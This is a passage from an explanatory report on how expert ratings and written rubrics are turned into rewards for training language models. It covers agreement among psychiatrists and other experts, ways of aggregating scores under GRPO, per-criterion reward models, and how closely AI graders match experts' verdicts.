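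The ICC also depends on how much the outputs differ. If one accountant had scored the memos 2, 2.5 and 3 and the other 3, 3.5 and 4, they would still differ by one point on each memo, but the variance between memos would fall to 0.25 and the ICC to 0.33. A low ICC can therefore mean that the raters disagree, that the outputs are similar, or both. By a common convention, an ICC below 0.40 is poor, 0.40 to 0.59 is fair, 0.60 to 0.74 is good, and 0.75 or more is excellent.

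### Three psychiatrists and one rubric

Jafari and colleagues tested whether expert scores are consistent enough to serve as ground truth in a field where mistakes can be fatal. They wrote messages from fictional users with problems ranging from attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) to suicidal thoughts, and varied how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 messages. Three psychiatrists with 4 to 13 years of clinical experience each scored all 360 responses on the eight factors in the researchers' rubric, which came to 2,880 scores per psychiatrist.

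| Factor | ICC, one rater | ICC, average of three | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 |
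| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 |
| All factors pooled | 0.269 | 0.525 | 0.147 |

Agreement was poor on every factor. The pooled ICC of 0.269 means that only about 27% of the variation in scores came from differences between the responses.

The psychiatrists' agreement was weak throughout, and somewhat weaker for high-risk responses. On a five-point scale, a score differed from the mean of the three by an average of 0.60 points when the danger was encouraging suicidal thoughts, 0.57 when it was encouraging self-harm, and 0.46 for ADHD. The gap between suicide and ADHD is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.02), but it is only 0.14 points. Jafari and colleagues describe suicide and self-harm as the areas of greatest disagreement, although disagreement was marginally higher for responses that might reinforce hallucinations.

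Agreement also varied with the model that wrote the response. On boundaries, the psychiatrists' scores differed from their mean by an average of 0.92 points for GPT-5 and 0.76 for Grok-4. A reliability figure for one model's outputs may therefore not hold for another's, or for the same model after further training.

After the scoring, the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes and found three different outlooks. Psychiatrist A first asked whether a response could hurt someone, and generally passed a harmless one even if it offered little help. Psychiatrist B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and so failed a safe but cold reply if it would make the user close the chat. Psychiatrist C stressed cultural context and the variety of people who might be reading, and gave the lowest scores overall.

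Their scores differed most on boundaries. C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses, while A's scores ranged from 3 to 5. C said a response earned a high score only if it reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. A thought it was enough for a response to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. Both positions are defensible, and Jafari and colleagues argue that more calibration would not reconcile them. In their view, longer discussion might only make the experts conform to one another, and adjudication requires a correct answer that may not exist. B likewise said that there is no objective test for a good response.

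The interviews support this explanation, but some of the disagreement may come from the rubric. On boundaries, a score of 2 meant that the response had no disclaimer and overstepped into diagnosis or treatment. No score clearly fit a response that had no disclaimer but did not overstep, so each psychiatrist had to decide which half of the description mattered more. With two separate criteria, "tells the user that it is an AI" and "recommends professional help when needed", A and C would probably have agreed on most responses. They would still have disagreed about whether reminding users that they are talking to an AI is essential, but a developer can address that openly when deciding how much weight to give each criterion.

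Some of the statistics can also be interpreted in other ways. Jafari and colleagues take the negative alpha for boundaries to mean that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others scored low, but a steady difference in strictness also makes alpha negative. If A gave every response a 4 and C gave every response a 2, alpha would be close to −1, even though neither rater's scores depended on the responses. The researchers interpret C's harm averages of more than 4.7 out of 5 as a sign that C saw the most harm, which fits with C being a strict rater. But the printed rubric defines a 5 as no foreseeable harm, and by that definition C saw the least.

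The study also had only three psychiatrists, one for each outlook, and each scored every response once. It therefore can't separate the effect of an outlook from an individual's habits, or show how often a psychiatrist would have scored the same response differently a second time. Jafari and colleagues present the study as proof that such disagreement between psychiatrists can happen, and call for other panels to repeat it.

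### Halo effects

A halo effect occurs when a rater's overall impression of an output influences their scores on separate criteria. An accountant who is impressed by a well-written memo may score its sources higher without checking them. Eight scores that all reflect one impression provide little more information for training than a single score.

The psychiatrists' scores for severity and likelihood of harm had a correlation of 0.914, so either score accounts for about 84% of the variation in the other. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the experts relied on a general sense of risk and did not separate the two factors. The rubric may also have contributed to the correlation, because a response with nothing harmful in it should get a 5 on both factors, and most scores were near the top of the scale.

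The correlation between empathy and boundaries scores also differed by psychiatrist. It was 0.90 for B, 0.40 for A and 0.05 for C. C's figure is hard to interpret because C gave nearly every response a 2 on boundaries, which left almost no variation to correlate with empathy. B's figure suggests that having B score both criteria added little information beyond scoring one.

To address the problem, Wu and colleagues told human annotators to score each dimension independently and told the AI grader that the dimensions rarely all deserve the same score. The grader's scores on the four dimensions still correlated with one another at 0.49 to 0.67. Some of that correlation is legitimate, since an agent that pursues the right goal also tends to use its information well. A stronger safeguard is to give each rater only one criterion, as DeepMind did with the rules for Sparrow. The rater then gives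 no overall score that could influence the criterion score, but several people have to read every output.

### What averaging can and cannot repair

When several raters score the same output, one person's generosity or carelessness partly cancels out another's. Averaging over k raters leaves the real differences between outputs intact and divides the remaining variance by k. If R is the ICC for one rater, the ICC for the average is:

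R(k) = R / [R + (1 − R) / k] = kR / [1 + (k − 1)R]

For the psychiatrists, R is 0.269. With three raters, the formula gives 0.807 / 1.538 = 0.525, the pooled figure in the table. It gives 0.746 with eight raters and 0.768 with nine, so passing the 0.75 threshold for excellent reliability would take nine psychiatrists. Active listening would take eight psychiatrists and boundaries would take 32. Boundaries alone would then require 11,520 scores for the same 360 responses.

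A high ICC for an average means that another panel from the same population would produce similar averages, even if the panelists don't share a standard. Suppose half of all psychiatrists would give a 2 to a response with no reminder that it comes from an AI, and the other half would give it a 4. As the panel grows, its average tends to get closer to 3, a score that none of them would give. If a vendor happens to recruit from a hospital where 70% would give the response a 2, the average settles just as reliably at 2.6.

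Averaging the scores can also train a model towards a response that no expert preferred. Suppose one group gives a 5 to a formal response with full disclaimers and a 1 to a warm response with none, while an equally large group does the reverse. Both responses average 3. If everyone gives 3.2 to a third response, with a little warmth and a partial disclaimer, training favours that one. It might be a sensible compromise or useless to both kinds of patient, and the averages don't show which.

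### Why some experts agree closely

Other studies report much higher agreement. The two writing tutors in *iRULER* scored the same 24 essays after a brief orientation. Their alpha was between 0.80 and 0.87 on each of the four criteria and 0.96 on the total score. These figures are imprecise because the sample is so small. For example, the 95% confidence interval for the content criterion runs from 0.55 to 0.95.

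For *ClawTrack*, three annotators with backgrounds in software engineering, data analysis and compliance auditing scored 50 steps from agents' trajectories, with an agreement of 0.874 (kappa). The main text attributes this figure to the experts who wrote the first rubrics, but the appendix on scoring attributes it to these annotators. Experts wrote rubrics for only 40 of the 320 tasks. A language model wrote the rest, which people then reviewed, so the annotators may not have been applying expert-written criteria.

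In *ProfBench*, two more specialists in the same field marked 1,127 of the judgements again. Fleiss' kappa was 0.912, the highest of these figures for judgements on separate criteria.

| Study | What the experts judged | Scale | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (*ProfBench*) | Professional reports, on criteria written for each task | Yes/no | Kappa 0.912 |
| Wu and colleagues | Steps in an agent's run, on anchors for each task | Several described levels | Kappa 0.874 |
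| Bai and colleagues | Short essays, on an established rubric | Several described levels | Alpha 0.80 to 0.87 |
| Borgohain and Mariathas | Medical responses, on 34 shared criteria | Yes/no | Kappa about 0.36 |
| Jafari and colleagues | Mental health responses, on eight general factors | Five described levels | Alpha −0.20 to 0.21 |

The tutors and the ClawTrack annotators agreed closely on scales with several levels, while the physicians often disagreed on yes/no judgments, so the yes/no format does not explain the difference in agreement.

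A better explanation is how concrete the criteria are. One *ProfBench* criterion requires a report to state that a breach of a fund's liquidity policy could hurt its credit rating, and a finance specialist can check whether the statement is there. HealthBench applies the same 34 criteria to many different conversations. Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models classify these criteria, and about 70% were classified as normative, meaning that they call for a judgement about what is appropriate. To answer yes or no to such a criterion, a physician has to decide how good a response must be to meet it. The physicians almost always agreed about clearly good responses and disagreed far more often about borderline ones.

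The wording of the criteria explains little of the disagreement within HealthBench. The criterion being applied accounts for only 4% to 7% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed, and normative wording accounts for about 1%. Differences in physicians' strictness account for only 2.4% of the variation in the marks, and leaving out seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Most of the variation is specific to individual cases. However, nearly all of these criteria are broad, so the dataset can't show how much physicians would disagree if their criteria were as specific as those in *ProfBench*.

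Missing information has a clearer effect. When a conversation was ambiguous or lacked context that a doctor would need, the odds that physicians disagreed were 2.55 times as high, which would raise a disagreement rate of 20% to 39%. Uncertainty in the medical evidence itself made no difference. The psychiatrists described a similar difficulty. B said that raters have to imagine who is receiving the response, and that two raters may imagine different people. Adding a few facts about the patient might therefore improve agreement more than rewriting the scale, although Borgohain and Mariathas estimate that missing information explains only about 3% of the variation.

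The studies also differ in other ways. The two tutors worked at the same language centre, the *ProfBench* criteria had already been reviewed, and some sets of outputs probably varied more in quality than others. None of these studies had the same experts judge the same outputs while changing only how concrete the criteria were. Agreement also doesn't show that the criteria capture what matters. Two accountants could agree perfectly on whether a memo contains a date, a form number and a source, even if they both knew the memo was bad.

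### When experts differ on principle

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that the right way to handle disagreement depends on why the developer asked for the judgements. He describes three possible roles for annotators. In the extension role, they stand in for the developer and try to answer as the developer would, so the developer can overrule any answer it disagrees with. In the evidence role, they tell the developer something it doesn't know, either about a fact or about what a community believes. In the authority role, they have a right to decide because they represent the public.

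Averaging or taking a majority vote makes sense when the experts are giving evidence about a fact. If accountants each have an independent 70% chance of getting a filing deadline right, a majority of three will be right 78% of the time, and a majority of nine will be right 90% of the time. This gain depends on there being a right answer. There is no right answer to whether a chatbot must remind every user that it is an AI, so polling more psychiatrists only measures more precisely how they are divided.

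Filtering has the same limitation. Wang and colleagues removed outliers and the most disputed examples for *HelpSteer3-Preference*. This is reasonable if the outliers are mistakes, but if they represent a minority view, the filter removes that view from the data. In mental health, the disputed examples it removes would often be those with the highest stakes.

Another option is to keep the raters' scores separate. Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their clinical outlook before they begin and storing it with every score. The developer of a crisis line could then give more weight to experts whose outlook suits people in immediate danger. Coyne points to jury learning, a method from 2022 that models each annotator separately and lets the developer choose whose judgements count and how much. Separate scores also show where experts disagree most, and a developer could send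 conversations of that kind to a person. But a model has to give each user one answer, so a developer who doesn't know who the users are will still have to decide later whose view to follow.

The developer can also put one person in charge, such as a lead psychiatrist who sets the standard. In Coyne's terms, this is closer to extension than to authority, because the other raters are trying to reproduce that person's judgement. OpenAI did something similar for InstructGPT. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they screened labellers partly by how often the labellers agreed with them. Putting one person in charge keeps the standard consistent and makes it clear who is responsible for it. But high agreement then shows only that the raters have learned the standard, not that the standard is good.

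The annotators would have authority in Coyne's sense only if they were a random or representative group of the public and the developer accepted their decision. A panel of psychiatrists does not qualify. Their training gives them better evidence about what helps patients, but it doesn't make them the patients' representatives. Jafari and colleagues note that patients, carers and community health workers may judge a response differently.

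Coyne warns against mixing the roles. A developer might hire psychiatrists for their independent judgement and then drop those who disagree with its own staff. The data would no longer be independent evidence, but the developer could still tell the public that experts had approved the model, making it seem that they shared responsibility for the developer's own decisions. Coyne's argument is conceptual, and he leaves future experiments to test how much annotators' answers change when their instructions suggest a different role.

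Coyne mainly recommends choosing a role for each criterion separately, which fits per-criterion feedback well. For the tax memo, the deadline is a fact, so the firm should rely on accountants or the tax rules. Whether the memo is clear to people without tax training depends on those readers, so a sample of business owners could judge it better than an accountant. The memo's tone is up to the firm. The psychiatrists' dispute could be split up in the same way, by first deciding whether the reminder is required and then checking whether each response includes it. Coyne acknowledges that someone still has to decide how much each criterion counts when they conflict, and that the same three roles are available for that decision.

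## How are criterion scores turned into a reward?

Most methods multiply each criterion score by a weight and add up the results to get a single reward for each output. The scores can come from a reward model trained on ratings or, more often since 2025, from an AI grader that checks each new output against written criteria. A single reward is easy to train on, but outputs with different faults can get the same one. AI graders also make mistakes. In a November 2026 test on law and finance criteria, they disagreed with experts on 17% to 28% of verdicts.

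### The weighted sum

Suppose a rubric has k yes/no criteria. Write c for the verdict on a criterion (1 if the output meets it, 0 if not) and w for the criterion's weight. The reward is:

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (sum of the positive weights)

Gunjal and colleagues call this explicit aggregation. *RAR²* (Yin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the negative weights of error criteria out of the divisor, so an output that has no errors and meets every other criterion gets a reward of 1.

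Suppose the accountant's rubric gives a tax memo 5 points for the correct deadline (essential), 3 for explaining how to get an extension (important) and 1 for estimating the penalty (optional). It takes off 4 points if the memo cites a source that doesn't exist. The positive weights add up to 9. The policy writes four memos for the same client, and GRPO compares their rewards:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

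A positive advantage makes an output more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely.

| Memo | Deadline (5) | Extension (3) | Penalty (1) | Invented source (−4) | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No | 8/9 | 1.67 |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No | 4/9 | −1.00 |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5/9 | −0.33 |
| 4 | Yes | No | No | No | 5/9 | −0.33 |

The rewards, in ninths, are 8, 4, 5 and 5. Their average is 5.5 and their standard deviation is 1.5, so memo 1's advantage is (8 − 5.5) / 1.5 = 1.67.

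Memos 3 and 4 get the same advantage even though they fail in different ways. Memo 3 is thorough but cites an invented source, while memo 4 has no invented sources but contains almost nothing beyond the date. It is common for different verdicts to earn the same reward, because the rubric allows 16 combinations of verdicts but only 12 different rewards. GRPO also applies the advantage to every word of a memo, so it discourages the correct deadline in memo 3 as much as the invented source.

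The divisor has no effect on these advantages, because it shrinks the rewards and their standard deviation equally. Phrasing the error criterion positively, as Gunjal and colleagues do with "the response avoids misinformation", doesn't change them either. If the accountant gave 4 points for citing no invented sources, the rewards would be 12/13, 8/13, 9/13 and 9/13, which give the same advantages. The divisor does matter when training subtracts the average reward without dividing by the standard deviation, as Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) do in *Rubricon*. Without a divisor, prompts with long rubrics would then have larger effects than prompts with short ones.

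### Keeping different faults apart

One remedy is a veto, which sets the whole reward to zero if an output contains a serious error. Another is to normalise each criterion's scores separately before adding them up. The table shows how each remedy would change the advantages of the four memos.

| Memo | Weighted sum | Veto on invented sources | Separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.67 | 1.31 | 1.66 |
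| 2 | −1.00 | −0.09 | −1.01 |
| 3 | −0.33 | −1.49 | −0.37 |
| 4 | −0.33 | 0.26 | −0.28 |

The veto separates memos 3 and 4 clearly, but memo 3's zero also lowers the group average, so training now encourages the nearly empty memo 4 and barely discourages memo 2, which has the wrong deadline. If the accountant adds a second veto for a wrong deadline, memos 2 and 3 both get zero, and the reward no longer distinguishes them. If every memo in a group triggers a veto, all the rewards are equal and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. A veto therefore works best for errors that are serious, fairly rare and easy to detect, since one mistaken verdict removes all credit for what the output did well.

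Separate normalisation comes from *GDPO* (2026), a variant of GRPO for training with several rewards. For each criterion, it subtracts the group's average score and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then adds up the results and normalises the totals across the training batch, so that they don't grow with the number of criteria. *Decomposer* (2026) explains that in an ordinary weighted sum, the criteria whose scores vary most can dominate the total even when other criteria have substantial weight. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves that adding the scores before normalising makes the advantage depend only on the total, while normalising each criterion first generally preserves differences between outputs that have the same total.

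For the four memos, however, the effect is small. The last column multiplies the normalised scores by the accountant's weights and treats the group as the whole batch. Memos 3 and 4 move apart by less than a tenth of a point, and training still discourages both. But the change can help in practice. *GDPO* reports better progress than GRPO on both format and correctness in a task that required calling software tools.

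Separate normalisation also gives rare verdicts more influence. If one output in a group of 16 cites an invented source, its score on that criterion is 3.9 standard deviations from the average, compared with 1 if half the group did so. This is useful if the verdict is right, but it magnifies the error if the grader made a mistake.

### Reward models with one output per criterion

Before AI graders became common, developers trained reward models to predict scores on separate criteria. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked crowd workers, not experts, to mark three kinds of error in answers to factual questions: irrelevant or repetitive phrases, false or unverifiable statements, and missing information. The researchers trained a reward model for each kind of error and weighted the models 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3, respectively.

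The policy received the relevance reward after each part of a sentence, the factual reward after each sentence, and the completeness reward at the end. Each relevance or factual reward equaled the model's weight, positive if the model found no error and negative if it found one. In the researchers' example, someone asks whether water boils faster at high altitudes. The answer's first sentence is relevant but false, so its reward is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. The second is relevant and true, so its reward is 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. The completeness model then adds 0.3.

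The researchers also trained a second policy on preferences collected from the same workers. People comparing the two policies' answers preferred the one trained on marked errors in 30.5% of cases and the one trained on preferences in 24.5%, with the rest tied. Both kinds of labelling took about six minutes per question, so this is a rare comparison of training results at equal labelling time. But the difference is modest, the workers were not specialists, and the policy was a small model from around 2019 that would be far weaker than any current one.

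The separate reward models were also easier to train. The factual model was correct on 77.8% of sentences and the relevance model on 69.6% of phrases. The completeness model picked the more complete of two answers 70.9% of the time, while the preference model picked the preferred answer only 57.2% of the time. Wu and colleagues suggest that judging one kind of error is less ambiguous than judging a whole answer.

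Because the criteria compete with one another, changing their weights predictably changed the kind of answer the policy learned to write. When the researchers raised the relevance weight from 0.2 to 0.4, the average answer shrank from 110 to 75 words or word fragments, and the share of sentences that the factual model accepted fell from 86% to 76%. When they removed the relevance model, the policy copied long passages from its sources, which made its answers very complete.

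ArmoRM (Wang et al., 2024) sets the weights automatically for each prompt. It predicts 19 ratings for each answer, including correctness, honesty and code readability. The researchers used eight datasets to train these predictions, ignoring any rating that a dataset lacked. Human annotators rated the 35,000 examples from HelpSteer, and GPT-4 rated the 240,000 from UltraFeedback.

A second, smaller network reads the prompt and assigns each rating a weight, and the weights add up to 1. It should give more weight to safety when a request could lead to a dangerous answer, and to correctness when the prompt is a maths question. The researchers trained this network on preference pairs, so ArmoRM learned to recognise each quality from the ratings and how much each one matters from the pairs. This weighting could solve the problem with the accountant's first two memos, where the memo that the accountant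 rejected had the higher unweighted total.

Most of the ratings rose with the length of the answer. To remove this bias, the researchers subtracted a multiple of the predicted verbosity rating from each of the others, choosing the multiple that made the correlation with verbosity zero. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the ordinary Bradley-Terry model it was built on. Some of that gain may come from additional training data, and the test does not involve training a policy.

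### AI graders that apply written criteria

An AI grader needs written criteria but no training on ratings. In the main experiments of *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, using GRPO with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. A model also wrote the criteria.

"Rubrics as Rewards" compared two ways of producing a reward. In explicit aggregation, the grader judged each criterion separately and a formula added up the weighted verdicts. The weights were 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding common errors. In implicit aggregation, the grader read the whole rubric, including the importance labels, and gave the response a single score from 1 to 10.

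The main baseline was a policy trained on a grader's score from 1 to 10 with no rubric. In relative terms, implicit aggregation did up to 31% better than this baseline on HealthBench and up to 7% better on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. It also did slightly but consistently better than training on a single score from a grader that had read a reference answer. A policy trained on the same generic criteria for every prompt, such as "response is concise", did worse than policies trained on criteria written for each prompt.

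In a smaller experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others. Using HealthBench let them include the criteria physicians had written for it. All three policies trained with rubrics used implicit aggregation.

| What the reward was based on | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| A single score, with no reference answer | 23.9% |
| A single score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
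| Criteria a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Criteria a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Criteria physicians wrote | 34.8% |

The physicians' criteria did about as well as criteria a model wrote from a reference answer. The 1.1-point gap is too small to favour either, since a very similar set-up scored 37.2% in another of the paper's experiments. Showing the grader a reference answer accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement from 23.9% to 35.9%, and rubrics accounted for the rest. The HealthBench results may overstate the rubric method's benefit, because the main experiments used GPT-4o-mini both to train the policies and to grade them. The improvement on GPQA-Diamond is smaller but does not depend on a grader's judgement.

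Implicit aggregation gave the best results overall. Gunjal and colleagues describe fixed weights as brittle and hard to tune, but easier to interpret. In another test, the score was 38.8% without importance labels and 37.2% with them, so there was no sign that the labels helped. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%. But with implicit aggregation, developers have no record of which criteria an output met, so they can't recompute the reward with new weights or check individual verdicts against an expert's. Being able to do these things is one of the main reasons for scoring criteria separately.

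Another method turns criterion scores back into preference pairs. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) had a language model write a checklist for each of 130,000 user instructions. The model examined responses of varying quality, listed their possible faults as yes/no questions, and gave each question a weight from 0 to 100.

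The policy wrote two responses to each instruction, and a larger model scored each response 25 times from 0 to 100 on every question. The researchers averaged these scores to reduce noise. Where a program could check a requirement, such as the number of times a letter appears, they averaged the program's result with the grader's. They then calculated a weighted average for each response and kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one question. They labeled the response with the higher average as preferred and used DPO to train the policy on these labels alone, without using the criterion scores directly.

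The table compares policies trained from the same starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on two tests of how well a model follows detailed instructions.

| How the researchers chose the preferred response | IFEval | InFoBench |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 77.3 | 78.1 |
| A grader's single score | 75.2 | 76.1 |
| A grader's scores on four fixed qualities | 74.6 | 80.0 |
| ArmoRM | 76.0 | 83.5 |
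| Skywork, a reward model with one score | 76.0 | 82.0 |
| Checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 |

The comparison with a single score is the most useful, because it used the same grader, the same 25 samples and a nearly identical prompt. Without the checklist, training made the policy slightly worse on both tests. The checklist policy was the only one to improve on all five of the researchers' tests. But checklists suit tests that count how many requirements a response meets. On AlpacaEval, a test of general conversation, the policy trained with Skywork did much better than the checklist policy. No human expert wrote a checklist or scored a response in this study, so it is evidence for using separate criteria but not for using expert feedback.

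In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) let an AI grader award any part of a criterion's weight instead of giving a yes/no verdict. A model wrote the questions and weighted criteria from about 100,000 scientific and technical documents. During training, the grader could see the source passage but the policy could not. After training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct earned 71.7% of the available points on new questions and improved on four reasoning tests. The reasoning scores were compared only with the original model's, so they don't show whether using separate criteria caused the improvement.

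They also explain why separate criteria can reduce noise. If the grader makes independent random errors of the same size on each criterion, the errors partly cancel out in the total. The number of equally weighted criteria that would give the same benefit is:

effective criteria = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

For the accountant's positive weights of 5, 3 and 1, this is 81 / 35 = 2.3. The three criteria reduce noise about as much as 2.3 equally weighted ones would, because most of the weight is on the deadline. Adding criteria doesn't help when the grader makes the same mistake on all of them, for example by trusting any memo that sounds confident.

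### Rewards for individual steps

A total reward also treats every part of an output alike. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sampled 1,000 mathematics solutions from a small model and had another model judge each step. It judged 18.2% of the steps wrong in solutions with the right final answer, and 49.9% of the steps right in solutions with the wrong one. Training on the final answer alone would encourage those wrong steps and discourage those right ones.

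Their method ties each criterion to the step it concerns. GPT-5 wrote the criteria by comparing correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem, and a smaller model graded the solutions. Again, no human expert took part. The criteria cover sound reasoning, known errors and exceptional insights. The criteria of each type share a fixed number of points, so a longer list doesn't increase the total. The grader decides whether a solution meets each criterion and which step shows it.

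The researchers add up the points for each step and compare them with the points for the same step in other solutions. They then add the result to the ordinary GRPO advantage for getting the right answer:

advantage of step k = advantage for the final answer + normalised criterion score for step k

Suppose four solutions to a problem earn 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and −0.1 points on step 2, because the last one contains an arithmetic error. The normalised scores are 0.58 for the first three and −1.73 for the last. If two of the four reach the right answer, each of those two has an answer advantage of 1. If the solution with the error is one of them, its second step gets an advantage of 1 − 1.73 = −0.73, so training discourages the mistake. Any step on which all four solutions earned the same points keeps an advantage of 1, so training does not discourage that step.

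On six mathematics tests, the policy trained this way averaged 72.5%, compared with 69.0% for one trained with a single rubric reward per solution. With a larger starting model, the averages were 75.8% and 73.1%. Xie and colleagues also checked the reasoning in 30 solutions. All 14 of this policy's solutions with the right answer were free of faulty steps, compared with 10 of 12 for the single-reward policy, but these samples are too small to show much.

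Normalising each step matters most. Without it, the average fell to 56.8% and the policy learned to write its whole solution as a single step. Combining the answer and criterion rewards before normalising them lowered the average by only about half a point.

This method faces two obstacles on work like the tax memo. First, a program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, which keeps the final-answer reward reliable even if the grader misjudges the steps, but a memo has no such check. Second, the method compares steps that have the same number. Step 3 may do roughly the same job in most solutions to one equation, but one agent might use its third step to search the IRS website while another is already writing.

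### How well AI graders reproduce experts' verdicts

All the methods that use an AI grader depend on its verdicts being close to an expert's. A single error can have a large effect. Suppose the grader wrongly marks memo 4 as explaining how to get an extension. Memo 4's reward rises from 5/9 to 8/9, the same as memo 1's. Its advantage rises from −0.33 to 0.98, and memo 1's falls from 1.67 to 0.98. Training would then encourage memo 4, which is nearly empty, as strongly as memo 1, which is the best.

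Tkachenko and colleagues tested four models as graders, using two prompts, on more than 3,400 of the specialists' verdicts from *ProfBench*. Cohen's kappa for agreement with the specialists ranged from 0.53 to 0.58, compared with 0.91 among the specialists. The two figures come from different samples and slightly different versions of kappa, but those differences are too small to explain the gap. The researchers' own prompt showed the grader the response and the criterion but not the task, which may have reduced its accuracy somewhat, although the original *ProfBench* prompt did no better overall.

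The AI graders still agreed with the specialists more often than non-experts did. On 367 of the criteria, GPT-5 mini's verdicts matched the specialists' 72.5% of the time, compared with 64.0% for non-experts. A developer who replaces specialists with ordinary annotators could therefore get worse verdicts than an AI grader would give.

GPT-5 mini was also very consistent, with verdicts that agreed across eight runs on 97.2% of the criteria. Most of its disagreements with the specialists were therefore systematic, and rerunning it would not correct them. If it tends to accept a vague statement where a finance specialist would want a figure, it will do so in every run, and the policy will learn that vague statements are enough.

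More recent graders do somewhat better. Yin and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese technology company Tencent, had experts judge responses to 100 training prompts from *PRBench*, using its expert-written criteria for law and finance. Two experts judged each item independently, and a third settled any disagreements. Claude Opus 5 agreed with the final verdict 82.9% of the time, GPT-6 Astra 81.6%, Tencent's Hy4 preview 75.4% and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b 72.2%. Their kappas, which correct for chance agreement, were between 0.41 and 0.63. Even the best grader would, on average, get two or three of the 16 verdicts on the accountant's four memos wrong.

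The RAR² method is meant to remove the least reliable verdicts from the reward. The grader judges each response five times on every criterion. If four responses get 5, 5, 0 and 0 yes verdicts on one criterion, that criterion separates them clearly. If they get 3, 2, 3 and 2 on another, the differences are probably noise. With only one verdict per response, both criteria could produce yes, yes, no, no, and GRPO would treat them as equally informative.

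To separate the two cases, RAR² estimates φ, the correlation between repeated verdicts on the same response. It then calculates the reliability of the average of the five verdicts with the formula used for the average of several psychiatrists' scores, replacing the ICC for one rater with φ. The reliability is 0.5 when φ is 1/6, which means that half the variation in the averages comes from real differences in how the grader judges the responses and half from noise. RAR² drops a criterion for a prompt if the estimated probability that its reliability reaches 0.5 is below 55%. It always keeps criteria with very large weights, so a noisy verdict can't remove a critical safety requirement.

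Unstable verdicts made up more than 40% of the criterion signals during training on HealthBench. Averaging the same number of verdicts and keeping every criterion gave HealthBench scores of 46.2% for a small policy and 69.7% for a larger one, while RAR² gave 49.7% and 74.3%. RAR² also helped on *PRBench* and on $OneMillion-Bench, a set of professional tasks. Experts wrote the criteria for all three benchmarks, and an AI grader applied them. When experts compared responses from the two small policies without knowing which was which, they preferred the RAR² policy in 72 of 100 HealthBench pairs and the other in 9. On *PRBench* the result was 79 to 18.

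The filter's benefit depends heavily on the threshold. With a threshold of 70% instead of 55%, the filter removed about a quarter of the HealthBench criteria, and the small policy scored 44.6%, worse than with no filter. Removing criteria at random lowered the score to 43.1%. A developer using a different grader or rubric would probably have to tune the threshold again.

Yin and colleagues also report that RAR² raises agreement with experts above 95%, but this figure is not comparable with the 72% to 83% for plain graders. For RAR², the experts could also answer that a criterion should not count for a response, and this was scored as agreement if RAR² had dropped that criterion. Dropping criteria cannot explain the whole increase, however. With gpt-oss-120b on *PRBench*, the plain grader was wrong on 27.8% of items and RAR² dropped 15.1%. Even if the plain grader had been wrong on every dropped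 item, about 12.7% of all items should still have had the wrong verdict, but RAR² and the experts reportedly gave opposite pass/fail verdicts on only 1.8%. The experts labelled the items separately for each method, so their own verdicts may have changed between the two rounds.

Filtering for consistency can't detect a grader that is consistently wrong. Yin and colleagues found that when the grader always chose its most likely answer, its verdicts became more stable, but its agreement with the experts fell by more than 15%. Developers still need some expert verdicts on the policy's own outputs to identify which criteria the grader misjudges.

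## What do the written reasons add?

A written reason can correct an output as well as judge it. For example, it can give the right deadline where a score could only mark the deadline as wrong. Developers use reasons to guide revised answers, to train models that write critiques, to check how a reward model arrives at its judgments, and to build the proxy reward. In the clearest test so far, a proxy trained on full critiques stayed reliable through much more training than one trained on scores alone, but a language model, not a human expert, wrote those critiques. Human reasons may be less reliable, because people can sincerely explain a choice they never made.

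### Reasons that guide a revised answer

The accountant's justification for scoring the deadline 0 gives the right date. Reinforcement learning needs a number, so it can't use that sentence directly. But a language model can use the sentence to rewrite the memo, and a developer can then train the policy to imitate the new version.

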